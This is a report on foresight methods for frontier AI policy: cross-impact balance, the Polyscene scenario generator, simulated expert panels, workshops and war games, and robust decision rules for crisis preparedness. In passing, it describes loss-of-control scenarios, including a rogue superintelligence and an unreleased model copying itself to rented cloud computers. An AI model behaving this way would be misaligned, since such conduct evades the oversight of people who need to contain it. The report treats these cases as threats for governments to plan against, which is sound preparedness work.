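The regulator assumes that closed models earn money for research, that a few rich companies lobby well against rules, and that misuse of open models makes voters demand them. Take fast progress, closed models and light rules. Fast progress gets +2 from closed models and +1 from light rules, a total of +3. Closed models get +2 − 1 = +1. Strict rules get +1 − 2 = −1, so light rules have more support. All three factors are in their best-supported state, and the combination passes. The full set looks like this:

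| Combination | Fast | Closed | Strict | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, closed, strict | +1 | +3 | −1 | No |
| Fast, closed, light | +3 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| Fast, open, strict | −3 | +3 | +3 | No |
| Fast, open, light | −1 | +1 | +3 | No |
| Slow, closed, strict | +1 | −1 | −3 | No |
| Slow, closed, light | +3 | −3 | −3 | No |
| Slow, open, strict | −3 | −1 | +1 | Yes |
| Slow, open, light | −1 | −3 | +1 | No |

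Morphological analysis would keep all eight, since no two of these states contradict each other. The two remaining combinations are also surprising, because fast progress by itself favours strict rules but ends up paired with light ones when the companies' lobbying outweighs its effect. Such indirect effects are hard to see without calculation. In Weimer-Jehle's own example, five people influence each other's opinions, and only two of 243 combinations remain. In both, two of the five people agree with each other although neither influences the other directly.

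The result can depend on a single score. A colleague might argue that a few companies are easier to supervise than thousands, and change the score for closed models' effect on strict rules from −2 to +1. Fast progress with closed models then leads to strict rules instead of light ones, while the other surviving scenario stays the same. The regulator now knows to investigate this disagreement first.

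Analysts can also start from an inconsistent combination, move every factor to its best-supported state and repeat. With the original scores, the combination of slow progress, open models and light rules switches to strict rules and then stops changing. But "slow, closed, strict" and "fast, open, light" keep turning into each other. The consistent combinations are the same however the analyst updates the factors, but Weimer-Jehle shows that such cycles can depend on the update method. The cycle therefore does not necessarily mean that policy would keep swinging back and forth.

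### Polyscene: scenarios as sequences of events

Cross-impact balance finds end states but not the events that lead to them. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, produces sequences of events. It treats scenario writing as a planning problem. Planning programs normally search for actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal, but Polyscene has no goal. The analyst describes the present, lists the events that could happen and sets a budget, which is the largest number of events allowed in one story. Each event has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards.

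Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis. The United States can resupply Israel only if war has broken out, and the oil cartel imposes an embargo only after the resupply. The cartel can also split, which allows economic growth. With at most three events, there are 14 possible sequences, including one with no events. Polyscene keeps two of them. In one, war is followed by resupply and then an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and then the economy grows.

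It rejects the rest using rules based on the usual criteria for good scenarios. In ten sequences, nobody responds to a war or a split, so they fail as stories. Two more leave the importer's ability to buy oil unchanged, so they are irrelevant to the decision. Other rules require each move to serve the actor's aims, respond to another actor, or prepare for a move that does either. The ending must also differ from what the organisation already expects.

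If several sequences lead to the same ending, Polyscene keeps one of them. It doesn't rank endings by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage, but users get no help in deciding which to prepare for. Its set of scenarios also lacks the surprise-free future that Wack kept so that managers would take the others seriously.

### The test on wars

Abdelwahed and colleagues ran a backtest starting on 1 January 2021 with six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They based 65 types of event, from public statements to attacks, on a 2002 catalogue for coding international news. News from the previous week determined whether relations between each pair of countries were neutral, tense or hostile.

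Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. With a budget of five events, Polyscene took about eight seconds on a laptop to find eight endings, each with one narrative:

| Countries at war at the end | Which wars happened by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Iran–Israel |
| Iran–US | Iran–US |
| Iran–Ukraine | None |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–US | Iran–US |
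| Iran–Israel and Iran–US | Both |
| Russia–US | None |
| Iran–US and Russia–US | Iran–US |
| Russia–Ukraine | Russia–Ukraine |

Five pairs go to war in at least one ending, and three of those five actually fought. None of the other ten pairs did. Each of the three wars also ends a scenario by itself.

The combinations were less successful. From 22 to 24 June 2025 all three wars were under way at once, but none of the eight endings includes all three. Raising the budget to seven events gives 11 endings, but none includes more than two wars. A correct ending can also follow a strange sequence of events. In the Russia–Ukraine narrative, Russia masses forces before attacking, as it did in reality, but Ukraine first appeals for support to Iran, which in fact supplied drones to Russia.

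### The test on shipping

The second backtest used 17 types of event to generate scenarios for a manufacturer or refiner that depends on one shipping route. An ending records whether the route is closed, whether ships have diverted and whether the company has stopped a production line. Polyscene found three endings for each of four routes.

| Route | What happened | What Polyscene caught or missed |
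|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | The *Ever Given* blocked it in March 2021; attacks diverted ships from December 2023, and European factories stopped in January 2024 | Caught the blockage and both diversions; missed the factory stops |
| Port of Baltimore | A ship hit a bridge in March 2024, which closed the port and diverted ships | Caught the closure and diversion, in the right order |
| Panama Canal | Drought reduced traffic from 2023, and Maersk moved one service's cargo by rail | Caught a diversion, but with a blockage as the cause and a sea route round South America |
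| Strait of Hormuz | None of the three endings occurred | Three endings that did not happen |

Abdelwahed and colleagues do not count the *Ever Given* as a success, because they used it to set the threshold for counting a route as closed. For the later Red Sea diversion, Polyscene's story again had the right ending but the wrong cause, a blocked canal instead of attacks on ships. The cause matters to anyone using the story to choose a precaution, because a naval escort does not help with a ship that has run aground.

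The missed factory stops included some at Tesla and Volvo Cars plants. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its parts stock, which already exceeds the five-event budget. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a larger budget could produce a stop, but raising it to seven events left the number of Suez endings at three. Because the model counts a long delay as several events, it did not reach a fairly ordinary consequence.

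### How much hindsight could explain

Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote their model after the wars, and they present the backtests as illustrations, not as standalone tests. However, several choices limit the role of hindsight. The shipping events come from sources published before 2021, and the thresholds for tense and hostile relations come from 2020 news. They also didn't need to tune the budget to catch the wars, because four events give the same five pairs.

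But Abdelwahed and colleagues also chose which four critical routes and six countries to include. Few people in January 2021 would have listed the port of Baltimore with Suez, Panama and Hormuz, and the six countries include every country that fought in the three wars. In scoring the results, the researchers count a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, but in the starting data a pair of countries is at war only if each side used force at least 280 times in a week.

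Polyscene probably identified the three wars mostly because of its starting data. Five pairs chosen at random from the 15 would include all three wars about 2% of the time. But seven pairs already appeared tense or hostile in the 2020 news, and the three wars were among them. Five pairs chosen at random from those seven would include all three wars 29% of the time. An analyst who listed all seven would have had four false alarms, compared with Polyscene's two. Polyscene's rules therefore improved on the news by leaving out China–US and Russia–Israel, which is a modest gain in a single test.

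A fairer test would fix the event list today, let someone else choose the countries or routes, and publish the endings before anyone knows which will occur.

### Language models as a panel of experts

Human experts take a long time to fill in a large table of scores. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave the task to a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The model simulated five experts on Germany's energy transition, who were instructed to argue, avoid agreeing too quickly and then settle on one answer for each item.

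The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which allow about 14.3 million combinations. Scoring every influence takes 1,890 judgements, nine for each of the 210 ordered pairs of factors. The panel also rated its confidence in each score. Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 cross-impact simulations of the years to 2050, varying the least certain scores most. Ten simulated stakeholders chose one of four resulting pathways, and three simulated modellers translated it into figures such as carbon prices.

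Anyone can inspect the discussion, which runs to more than 250,000 words. But Ross and Ross report no comparison with human experts, so the study shows that the procedure works from start to finish but leaves the accuracy of its scores untested. The instructions also narrowed the outcome by requiring the stakeholders to favour pathways that reached net zero by 2050, and a screening step removed pathways with late rushes or sudden jumps without a credible explanation. In a study of AI, the same screen could remove the breakthrough scenarios.

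Comparisons with people do exist for numerical estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used simulated panels to repeat studies in which human experts had estimated how much AI would help cybercriminals. In one study, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of the first human panel, and one simulated with Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points away. The simulated panels matched people best near known baselines and less well on distant extrapolations, which scenario writers need most.

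Lorenz and Fritz also give a reason to doubt panels that run on a single model. In the first round, different personas on the same model were 2.4 points apart, and the same persona on different models was 4.8 apart. After simulated discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five experts played by one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five. Ross and Ross mention the obvious remedy of having a different model play each expert.

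The evidence for stories is thinner. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes 8,356 model-written scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. Workers rated 450 of them, averaging 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but only about 3 for originality and rarity. In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), Gemini agreed with the direction of sleep specialists' answers on 95% of items but lacked their practical insight. This fits the conclusion of *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, 2024) that AI can add perspectives to a panel but cannot replace its experts.

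How well a scenario is written is a poor guide to its quality. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) found that 42 specialists could not reliably tell one-sentence scenarios by these models from ones written by people. Yet GPT-4 wrote almost the same sentence about hydrogen for 2030, 2040 and 2050. Newer models may well handle dates better, but a reader who sees only one scenario at a time would still have trouble noticing this kind of repetition.

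### Breakthroughs outside the list

A search can only recombine the events it is given. Polyscene could not generate a scenario in which Maersk moved its cargo across Panama by rail because its list had no rail link, and a larger budget would not have added one. Similarly, the three-factor example above cannot produce AI that keeps learning after release, since none of its factors has that state. A language model can suggest an event that its users had not listed, but it learned from what people had already written, and the workers' ratings give little reason to expect radical novelty.

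Analysts can get around part of this limit by supposing a breakthrough, as in *AI 2027*, and adding it to the list. For instance, they could add an event in which a company's models start learning from each day's work, so that the version in use no longer matches the version a regulator tested. Polyscene could then combine this event with a theft of the model or a law that requires tests only at release. A person still has to think of the breakthrough, but the search may find consequences that the person missed.

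### Use in frontier AI policy

Neither cross-impact balance nor Polyscene appears to have a published application to frontier AI policy. The most similar method in use is the morphological analysis by Özcan and colleagues. Simulated panels have come closer to the subject. In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts with randomly chosen nationalities and careers. Over five rounds, the panel discussed the future of generative AI and identified geopolitical tension, economic inequality and regulation as important. Most human workshops would have produced the same list, and the study had no human panel for comparison.

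*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used the same model to simulate 50 forecasters for work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that simulated experts had not been empirically validated. The participants still wanted to test simulated experts, because few people understand both AI development and a field such as biosecurity, and consulting those few is expensive.

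A regulator could already use a simulated panel to add events to the list before a workshop, where a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes. But people who can defend their reasons should set the scores, because changing one score in the example above was enough to replace light rules with strict ones.

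## Workshops and role-play with officials, and whether scenarios change judgement

Most officials who encounter AI scenarios do so in workshops. Someone describes a future, a group discusses what it would mean, and the organisers write up the results. The organisers hope participants will make better decisions afterwards, but few check whether they do.

### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025 about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day-long workshop on what advanced AI could mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight agency, facilitated two of the groups and later published four AI scenarios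 of its own in *Foresight on AI* (2026). The published account of the workshop quotes participants without giving their names or affiliations.

The organisers described the futures in a background paper sent out beforehand. Combining five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers (many, two or one) gave them 30 possible futures, from which they chose five. They favoured extreme ones because these are harder to handle and usually neglected. They left out futures in which AI reaches human level and stays there, since they thought that running many fast copies of such a system would soon lead to superintelligence. They also left out AI that is less capable than people but hard to control, so no group started from a fairly ordinary problem, such as a model of today's ability that often fails to follow its instructions.

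The published account gives no group scores for plausibility or severity. The plausibility views in the table are those of Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who wrote the account, and the last column lists the groups' main fears.

| Future in 2030 | The writers on its plausibility | What the groups feared |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: barely more capable than today, but easier to control | Unlikely; included as a lower limit | Wide adoption transforms national security even without better AI |
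| Precarious Precipice: advanced, but below human level | Progress could level off or take off at any time | Lost expertise, mass unemployment, easier cyber and biological attacks |
| Hypercompetition: several controllable superintelligences | Reliable control by 2030 is very unlikely | A new cold war and pre-emptive attacks |
| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | The same doubt about control | Nuclear strikes, permanent rule by one group |
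| Rogue superintelligence | Control methods do not look on track to be ready in time | Human extinction or enslavement |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the main assumption behind three of these five futures "highly unrealistic". AI Stall assumes that AI hardly improves, while Hypercompetition and Hyperpower assume that people can control a superintelligence by 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept the last two because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them. Anyone who accepts their judgement is left with two futures, one in which AI stops just short of human level and one in which nobody controls AI.

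The organisers split Hypercompetition into company and state versions, and Hyperpower into American and Chinese versions, so five of the seven discussions were about superintelligence. The two Hyperpower versions differed only in who owned the technology, so the discussions show how much participants' own assumptions mattered. Participants who discussed American control feared that an adversary would launch a nuclear strike to prevent it, but some also thought the system might solve most of the world's problems. Those who discussed Chinese control identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They relied on the United States remaining Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping to be "on their good side".

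### The case for preparing for the hardest futures

Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prepare for every future, but especially for the fastest progress, because governments are least ready for it. They argue that there is credible evidence these futures are possible and that the stakes are enormous. They consider it irresponsible to have no plan, even if human-level AI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years.

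Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into two kinds. "No regrets" policies, such as protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks, would help in most futures. "Necessary bets", such as an international agreement that could stop anyone from building superintelligence, matter mainly in one future. The usual advice is to carry out the no-regrets policies and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would start on both now, because AI could advance too suddenly for governments to act later, and because they think the costs are modest compared with the possible harm.

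The argument works well for cheap precautions that take time to set up, such as a plan for disconnecting a data centre in an emergency. It is weaker for expensive policies, because their value depends on how much they reduce the risk, which a 5% chance of disaster does not show. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $50 billion. A policy that cuts the risk by a tenth is then worth up to $5 billion, but one that cuts it by a thousandth is worth only up to $50 million.

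Some of the bets also conflict. For AI Stall, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend removing regulatory obstacles so that people adopt AI faster. For Precarious Precipice, they recommend international limits, if needed, on how much of society's work AI takes over. A government cannot fully do both, so it still has to judge which future is more likely.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's conclusion also lost some of its qualifications when others cited it. In an August policy paper, the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) wrote that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years, and attributed this conclusion to the exercise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had asked governments to prepare for a full range of futures that included this possibility, and had noted that participants did not necessarily agree with everything in their account. A reader of the shorter version could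 easily mistake one scenario for the workshop's forecast.

### Consulting experts without a scenario

Another approach is to ask experts what worries them before showing them any futures. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, came closer to this with a policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that explores disagreements instead of pushing experts towards consensus. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 answered at least one of two rounds between April and June 2024. Most were academics, policymakers or think-tank staff, and only three worked in industry. The experts rated statements and explained their ratings in their own words. But the researchers wrote the statements, so the experts could raise their own concerns freely only in their comments.

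In the first round, 22 experts each chose up to three main risks that AI poses to democratic societies. Twelve chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation and nine chose discrimination. Only five chose the safety and security of advanced AI. About four in five thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. While 86% considered strong global governance by 2030 desirable, only 28% thought it likely.

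When asked in the second round how to keep European AI rules up to date, the experts gave the highest rating to sufficient resources for the authorities that enforce them, and the lowest to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Enforcement staff are useful at almost any pace of progress, so this advice depends less on a forecast than most of the advice from Ottawa does.

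None of the survey's fixed questions covered AI that surpasses people or improves itself, and its list of risks left out war, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some experts raised threats to humanity's survival in their comments, while others said nearer-term harms concerned them more. The survey's focus on democracy partly explains these omissions, and AI was much less capable in mid-2024. Still, most experts expected AI to outpace governments, and the survey included no question about what would happen if it did so by a wide margin.

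Both groups worried about concentrated power, the European experts in a few large American companies and the Ottawa participants in one faction with technology too powerful for anyone else to resist. The European experts favoured antitrust rules and public computing infrastructure, while the Ottawa participants recommended emergency plans and new international bodies. The method alone may not explain the difference, because the Ottawa workshop took place about nine months later and included intelligence officials.

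### Role-play in Intelligence Rising

In a role-play, participants act inside an imagined future and deal with other people's reactions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced an early version of the best-documented AI game, which its designers had already run 30 times. They wanted the game to reveal important decisions, teach players about AI strategy and expose gaps in research. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of the successor, Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

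Players form four teams, two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or blockading Taiwan, and decides which AI research to pursue. It does not know what the other teams have chosen, and it can keep its own moves secret. A facilitator then works out the results, using dice for uncertain outcomes. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that changes society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to determine whether it is safe.

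Companies usually raced each other, telling governments that safety was important while often neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the leading team the chance to delay deployment, but immediate safety concerns never led a team to accept. Some players paused development earlier, and those games often ended better. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one important team secretly broke the agreement. Governments tended to react to problems AI had already caused, and their policies rarely kept up.

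Some of these results follow from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments were slow is partly an assumption. The players' refusal to delay deployment is more informative because they had a real choice, but they were also trying to win and didn't have to live with the consequences.

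The evidence also depends heavily on the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper. They regularly exchanged experiences, so their accounts are not independent, and records written after play cover only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from groups interested in AI strategy or risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities among the kinds of groups that booked games, but not government.

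Most games with a recorded location took place in Britain, the United States or continental Europe. The finding that players representing China behaved more consistently and responsibly than those representing the United States therefore shows how these players imagined the Chinese government. The games are more useful for discovering how a plan might fail than for estimating how likely real governments are to make the same mistakes.

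### Whether scenarios improve judgement

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising thought players' beliefs changed a lot, but they based this on impressions formed during and just after the games. To show that scenarios improve judgement, researchers would need to compare participants with people who did not use scenarios, and they would need a way to tell which decisions were better.

Phadnis et al. (2017) searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two of these, published in 1993 and 1996, examined confidence and reached opposite conclusions. This matters for AI policy because an exercise meant to teach officials about uncertainty could instead make them more confident in whichever future they discussed.

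The third experiment, reported in Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), was more encouraging. It tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. For example, an official may support a rule that keeps 90 of 100 AI products on sale but oppose one that removes ten. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis et al. note that the students rated their own decisions, and people who have worked hard on a plan may overrate it.

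*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) used a task closer to a regulator's work. Participants used software to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with the future presented either as scenarios or as a forecast. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst cases.

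Whether that is better judgement depends on how likely the worst cases are. Suppose one fishing strategy earns $100 million in normal years but only $10 million if fish stocks collapse, while a robust strategy earns $70 million either way. The robust strategy earns more on average only if the chance of collapse is above one in three. A government that cannot tolerate earning only $10 million may still prefer the robust strategy when collapse is less likely than that, but the experiment does not show that it should.

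*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation in which a successful strategy stopped working. Players who imagined several futures were more likely to switch to a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had done before. Switching was necessary to succeed in this game, so it was an improvement. A regulator whose rules worked for earlier AI models could face a similar problem, but would not know in advance that the old approach was bound to fail.

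Evidence from working managers is limited. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) studied four companies and found that participants moved towards more intuitive decision-making. It is unclear whether this helped them. Phadnis et al. cite a field study that linked scenario planning to faster growth, but successful companies may have more money to spend on planning. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* found that scenarios influenced executives' judgements about long-range decisions, but it tested only a single use, so it does not show whether repeated practice makes executives better at such decisions.

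None of these studies tested officials who make AI policy, though two from 2026 come closer in other respects. In one, *The As-If Machine*, participants worked with AI to create personalised simulations of long-term policy risks related to science funding and satellites. In two experiments, the risks felt closer to them than to people who had read an expert's account, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move an average person to roughly the 64th percentile of the comparison group. The effect on policy attitudes was less reliable, so a vivid exercise may make a danger feel closer without changing what people want to do about it.

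*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The participants had chosen to attend, and the event was not a scenario exercise. Still, the results suggest that organisers can greatly change newcomers' estimates in one session, whether or not the new estimates are more accurate.

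### When organisers steer participants

Organisers can steer a workshop by choosing which futures it considers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote their account for an initiative that promotes international governance of AI risks, and their main response to all three superintelligence scenarios is international cooperation. They may well be right, but participants who spend the day on problems that no country can solve alone are likely to reach the same conclusion. The designers of Intelligence Rising openly steered players to consider rapid progress, by making technology advance faster than they themselves expected. They later found that the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate.

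Organisers can reply that without their help, groups stay close to what they already know. Intelligence Rising gives some support for this. Players usually began with privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, much like the European experts, and moved on to catastrophic risks only as the game advanced. Some government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were developing the most powerful AI in the game. Players also resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to determine the future, although the facilitators cited the East India Company as a precedent. In Ottawa, the organisers put a similar possibility on the agenda.

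Events since 2024 also support the reply. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development, a possibility the European survey had no question about.

This is a good reason for organisers to add futures, but they can keep the participants' own as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes a day-long exercise in which more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and civil society representatives discussed AI in nuclear command systems. It too used prepared scenarios, set in four hypothetical worlds. The British experts voted on combinations that analysts had already formed, and the Centre for Future Generations asked its reviewers to comment on finished drafts. None of these procedures shows which futures the participants would have proposed on their own.

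To find out whether scenarios change judgement, organisers could ask each participant, before sending any background material, to write down privately the three futures the government should prepare for and how to divide a fixed budget among them. The organisers could then add their own futures, labelled as theirs, and ask for a new budget at the end of the day and again six months later. With 60 officials, they could give scenarios to half and a forecast based on the same evidence to the other half, as in the fisheries experiment. To test accuracy as well as changes of mind, they could ask both groups to estimate the chances of a few events that will be easy to check within a year, such as whether a leading company will release a model before outside evaluators have tested it.

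## A pilot that turns scenarios into priorities for government

After a scenario workshop, officials still have to choose a policy, and they may disagree about AI progress as much as before. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public bodies cannot rely on one forecast of progress to 2030 and should revise their controls as evidence arrives. Officials can act before the dispute is settled if some policy does tolerably well under each side's assumptions.

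### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, starts from a proposed policy. Analysts test the policy in many futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then revise it. In conventional decision analysis, by contrast, the parties first agree how likely each future is and then choose the policy with the best average result. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends robust decision making for futures that are hard to predict. Water agencies, for example, have used it to test supply plans in computer simulations of many combinations of climate and demand.

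A small invented table shows the principle. In it, a government can wait for evidence of harm, prepare by hiring testers and passing reserve powers, or license the most capable models now. Each policy has a score out of 100 in each of the OECD's four futures, based on the harm it prevents and what it costs.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
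| Prepare | 80 | 75 | 65 | 40 |
| License now | 45 | 50 | 60 | 80 |

Regret is the cost of having chosen wrongly, in the definition that *Robust decision-making* (2025), a university lecture, gives. If V(p, f) is the score of policy p in future f, the regret is

R(p, f) = max V(q, f) − V(p, f)

where the maximum is over all the policies q on the list. If progress accelerates, a government that prepared scores 40 when it could have scored 80, so its regret is 40. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

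| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 35 | 80 | 80 |
| Prepare | 20 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| License now | 55 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 55 |

Now suppose that the government's advisers form two camps. The first gives the four futures probabilities of 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%, and the second gives them 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%. The choice depends on the rule:

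| Rule | Wait | Prepare | License now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average, first camp | 76.5 | 73.75 | 51 | Wait |
| Best average, second camp | 29 | 57.25 | 65.75 | License now |
| Highest worst score | 0 | 40 | 45 | License now |
| Smallest largest regret | 80 | 40 | 55 | Prepare |
| Most futures scoring at least 60 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Prepare |

Preparing is neither camp's first choice, but both can accept it. By their own estimates, the first camp would lose 2.75 points compared with its first choice, and the second would lose 8.5. If the government took the other camp's first choice instead, the first camp would expect to lose 25.5 points and the second 36.75. Preparing also gives the best average result for a minister who thinks the second camp has between a 9% and a 73% chance of being right.

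The result depends on which futures and policies are listed. Without the "stalls" column, the largest regret from licensing falls to 30, below the 40 from preparing, and the choice switches to licensing. A department working from the British futures, which include no true plateau, could make this switch without noticing. Adding a policy that nobody would choose can have the same effect. Suppose a ban on new models scores 0, 10, 30 and 100. The regret from preparing in the last future rises to 60, while the largest regret from licensing stays at 55, so the choice again switches to licensing. People who refuse to state probabilities can therefore still influence the result through the futures and policies they list.

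The table also shows where to improve the chosen policy, so the method does more than select from fixed options. Preparing does worst if progress accelerates. Suppose officials add a provision that starts licensing once AI passes an agreed test, and this raises the policy's score in that future from 40 to 65. Its largest regret then falls from 40 to 20.

### Four kinds of crisis, eight scenarios each

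The scores are the hard part because nobody has a trusted model of how much harm an AI licensing law would prevent, whereas a water agency can simulate a drought. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use ratings by people instead in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a pilot from August 2026. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis, without taking a position on how likely the crisis is.

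They describe each government capability as an action on a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. Their list has 65 of these. To test them, they collected scenarios in four threat classes, each with three yes-or-no axes:

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the AI | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has improved itself or has not |
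| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | The actor has authority or lacks it | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or not | Authorised or not | Few or many hold the AI |
| AI and cyberattack | Intended or not | Few or many hold the AI | AI acts alone or a person approves |

That makes eight combinations in each class and 32 in all. The paper gives the total as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to have no scenario.

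Mengesha and colleagues fill the combinations with scenarios chosen for variety rather than likelihood. Ranking scenarios by likelihood would bring back the dispute the method is meant to avoid, and even the most probable one will probably not happen as written. They also cite a case in which officials simply listed the dangers on their minds. In the 2000s the United States derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and the list was skewed toward terrorism as a result.

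Filling in a grid means writing scenarios that nobody had asked for. Under concentration of power, one combination is unintended, authorised and autonomous. In a scenario that fits, ministries might lawfully hand routine decisions to AI systems until no official can overrule them. A security service asked to list threats would be unlikely to propose this, because no one is plotting anything. Under biology, the unintended and authorised combinations add accidents in legitimate laboratories to the more familiar scenarios about terrorists.

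The researchers took every scenario from published sources, so these futures are new to an official list but not to the literature. When several scenarios fitted one combination, they chose the more severe. The set would still miss any breakthrough that nobody has written about and any distinction the axes leave out. For example, no axis records whether the crisis starts in the government's own country, which would decide whether the government could order a data centre to shut down.

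### Three gates and two scales

For each pair of scenario and capability, the raters answer five questions. The first three have yes-or-no answers:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could do the job?

Effectiveness is then rated negligible, partial or major, where major means that the capability changes the course of the crisis. Externalities, meaning the harm that the government's own action causes, are rated low, significant or severe.

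In one case the paper mentions, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. The following ratings of the power to make cloud companies switch machines off are only illustrative. The power is applicable, and its effectiveness is major if officials use it before the model spreads further. It is necessary if no one else can stop the machines. Its externalities may be significant, because hospitals and banks rent space in the same buildings. It is not deployable if ministers would first need a new law.

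Timing can change all of these answers, so the raters divide each scenario into steps. They look for the earliest step at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could still reach its target. Raters also write down their reasons before giving a score, so later readers can see whether two raters disagreed about the crisis or only about the rating scale.

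The ratings probably overstate the value of coordination because raters assume, by convention, that whatever is needed to act on a capability's output is already in place. Bringing the right agencies together looks valuable if those agencies can then cut off an AI system, but a government that funded only the coordination would get much less than the rating implies.

### What the decision rules agreed on

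A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities by counting the share of scenarios in which a capability meets a condition. Mengesha and colleagues compare five:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps at least partly, without severe externalities |
| Decisive-only | Has a major effect, without severe externalities |
| Do-no-harm | Helps at least partly, at the cost of money and effort alone |
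| Load-bearing | Helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | Does the same in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Most rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. This result comes from only 13 of the 65 capabilities, which the researchers rated themselves, at most twice each. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination is useful in most crises but seldom ends one. Under that rule, mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, which fits one scenario in 28, while containing deployed AI rose to 0.32, or nine in 28, the highest score.

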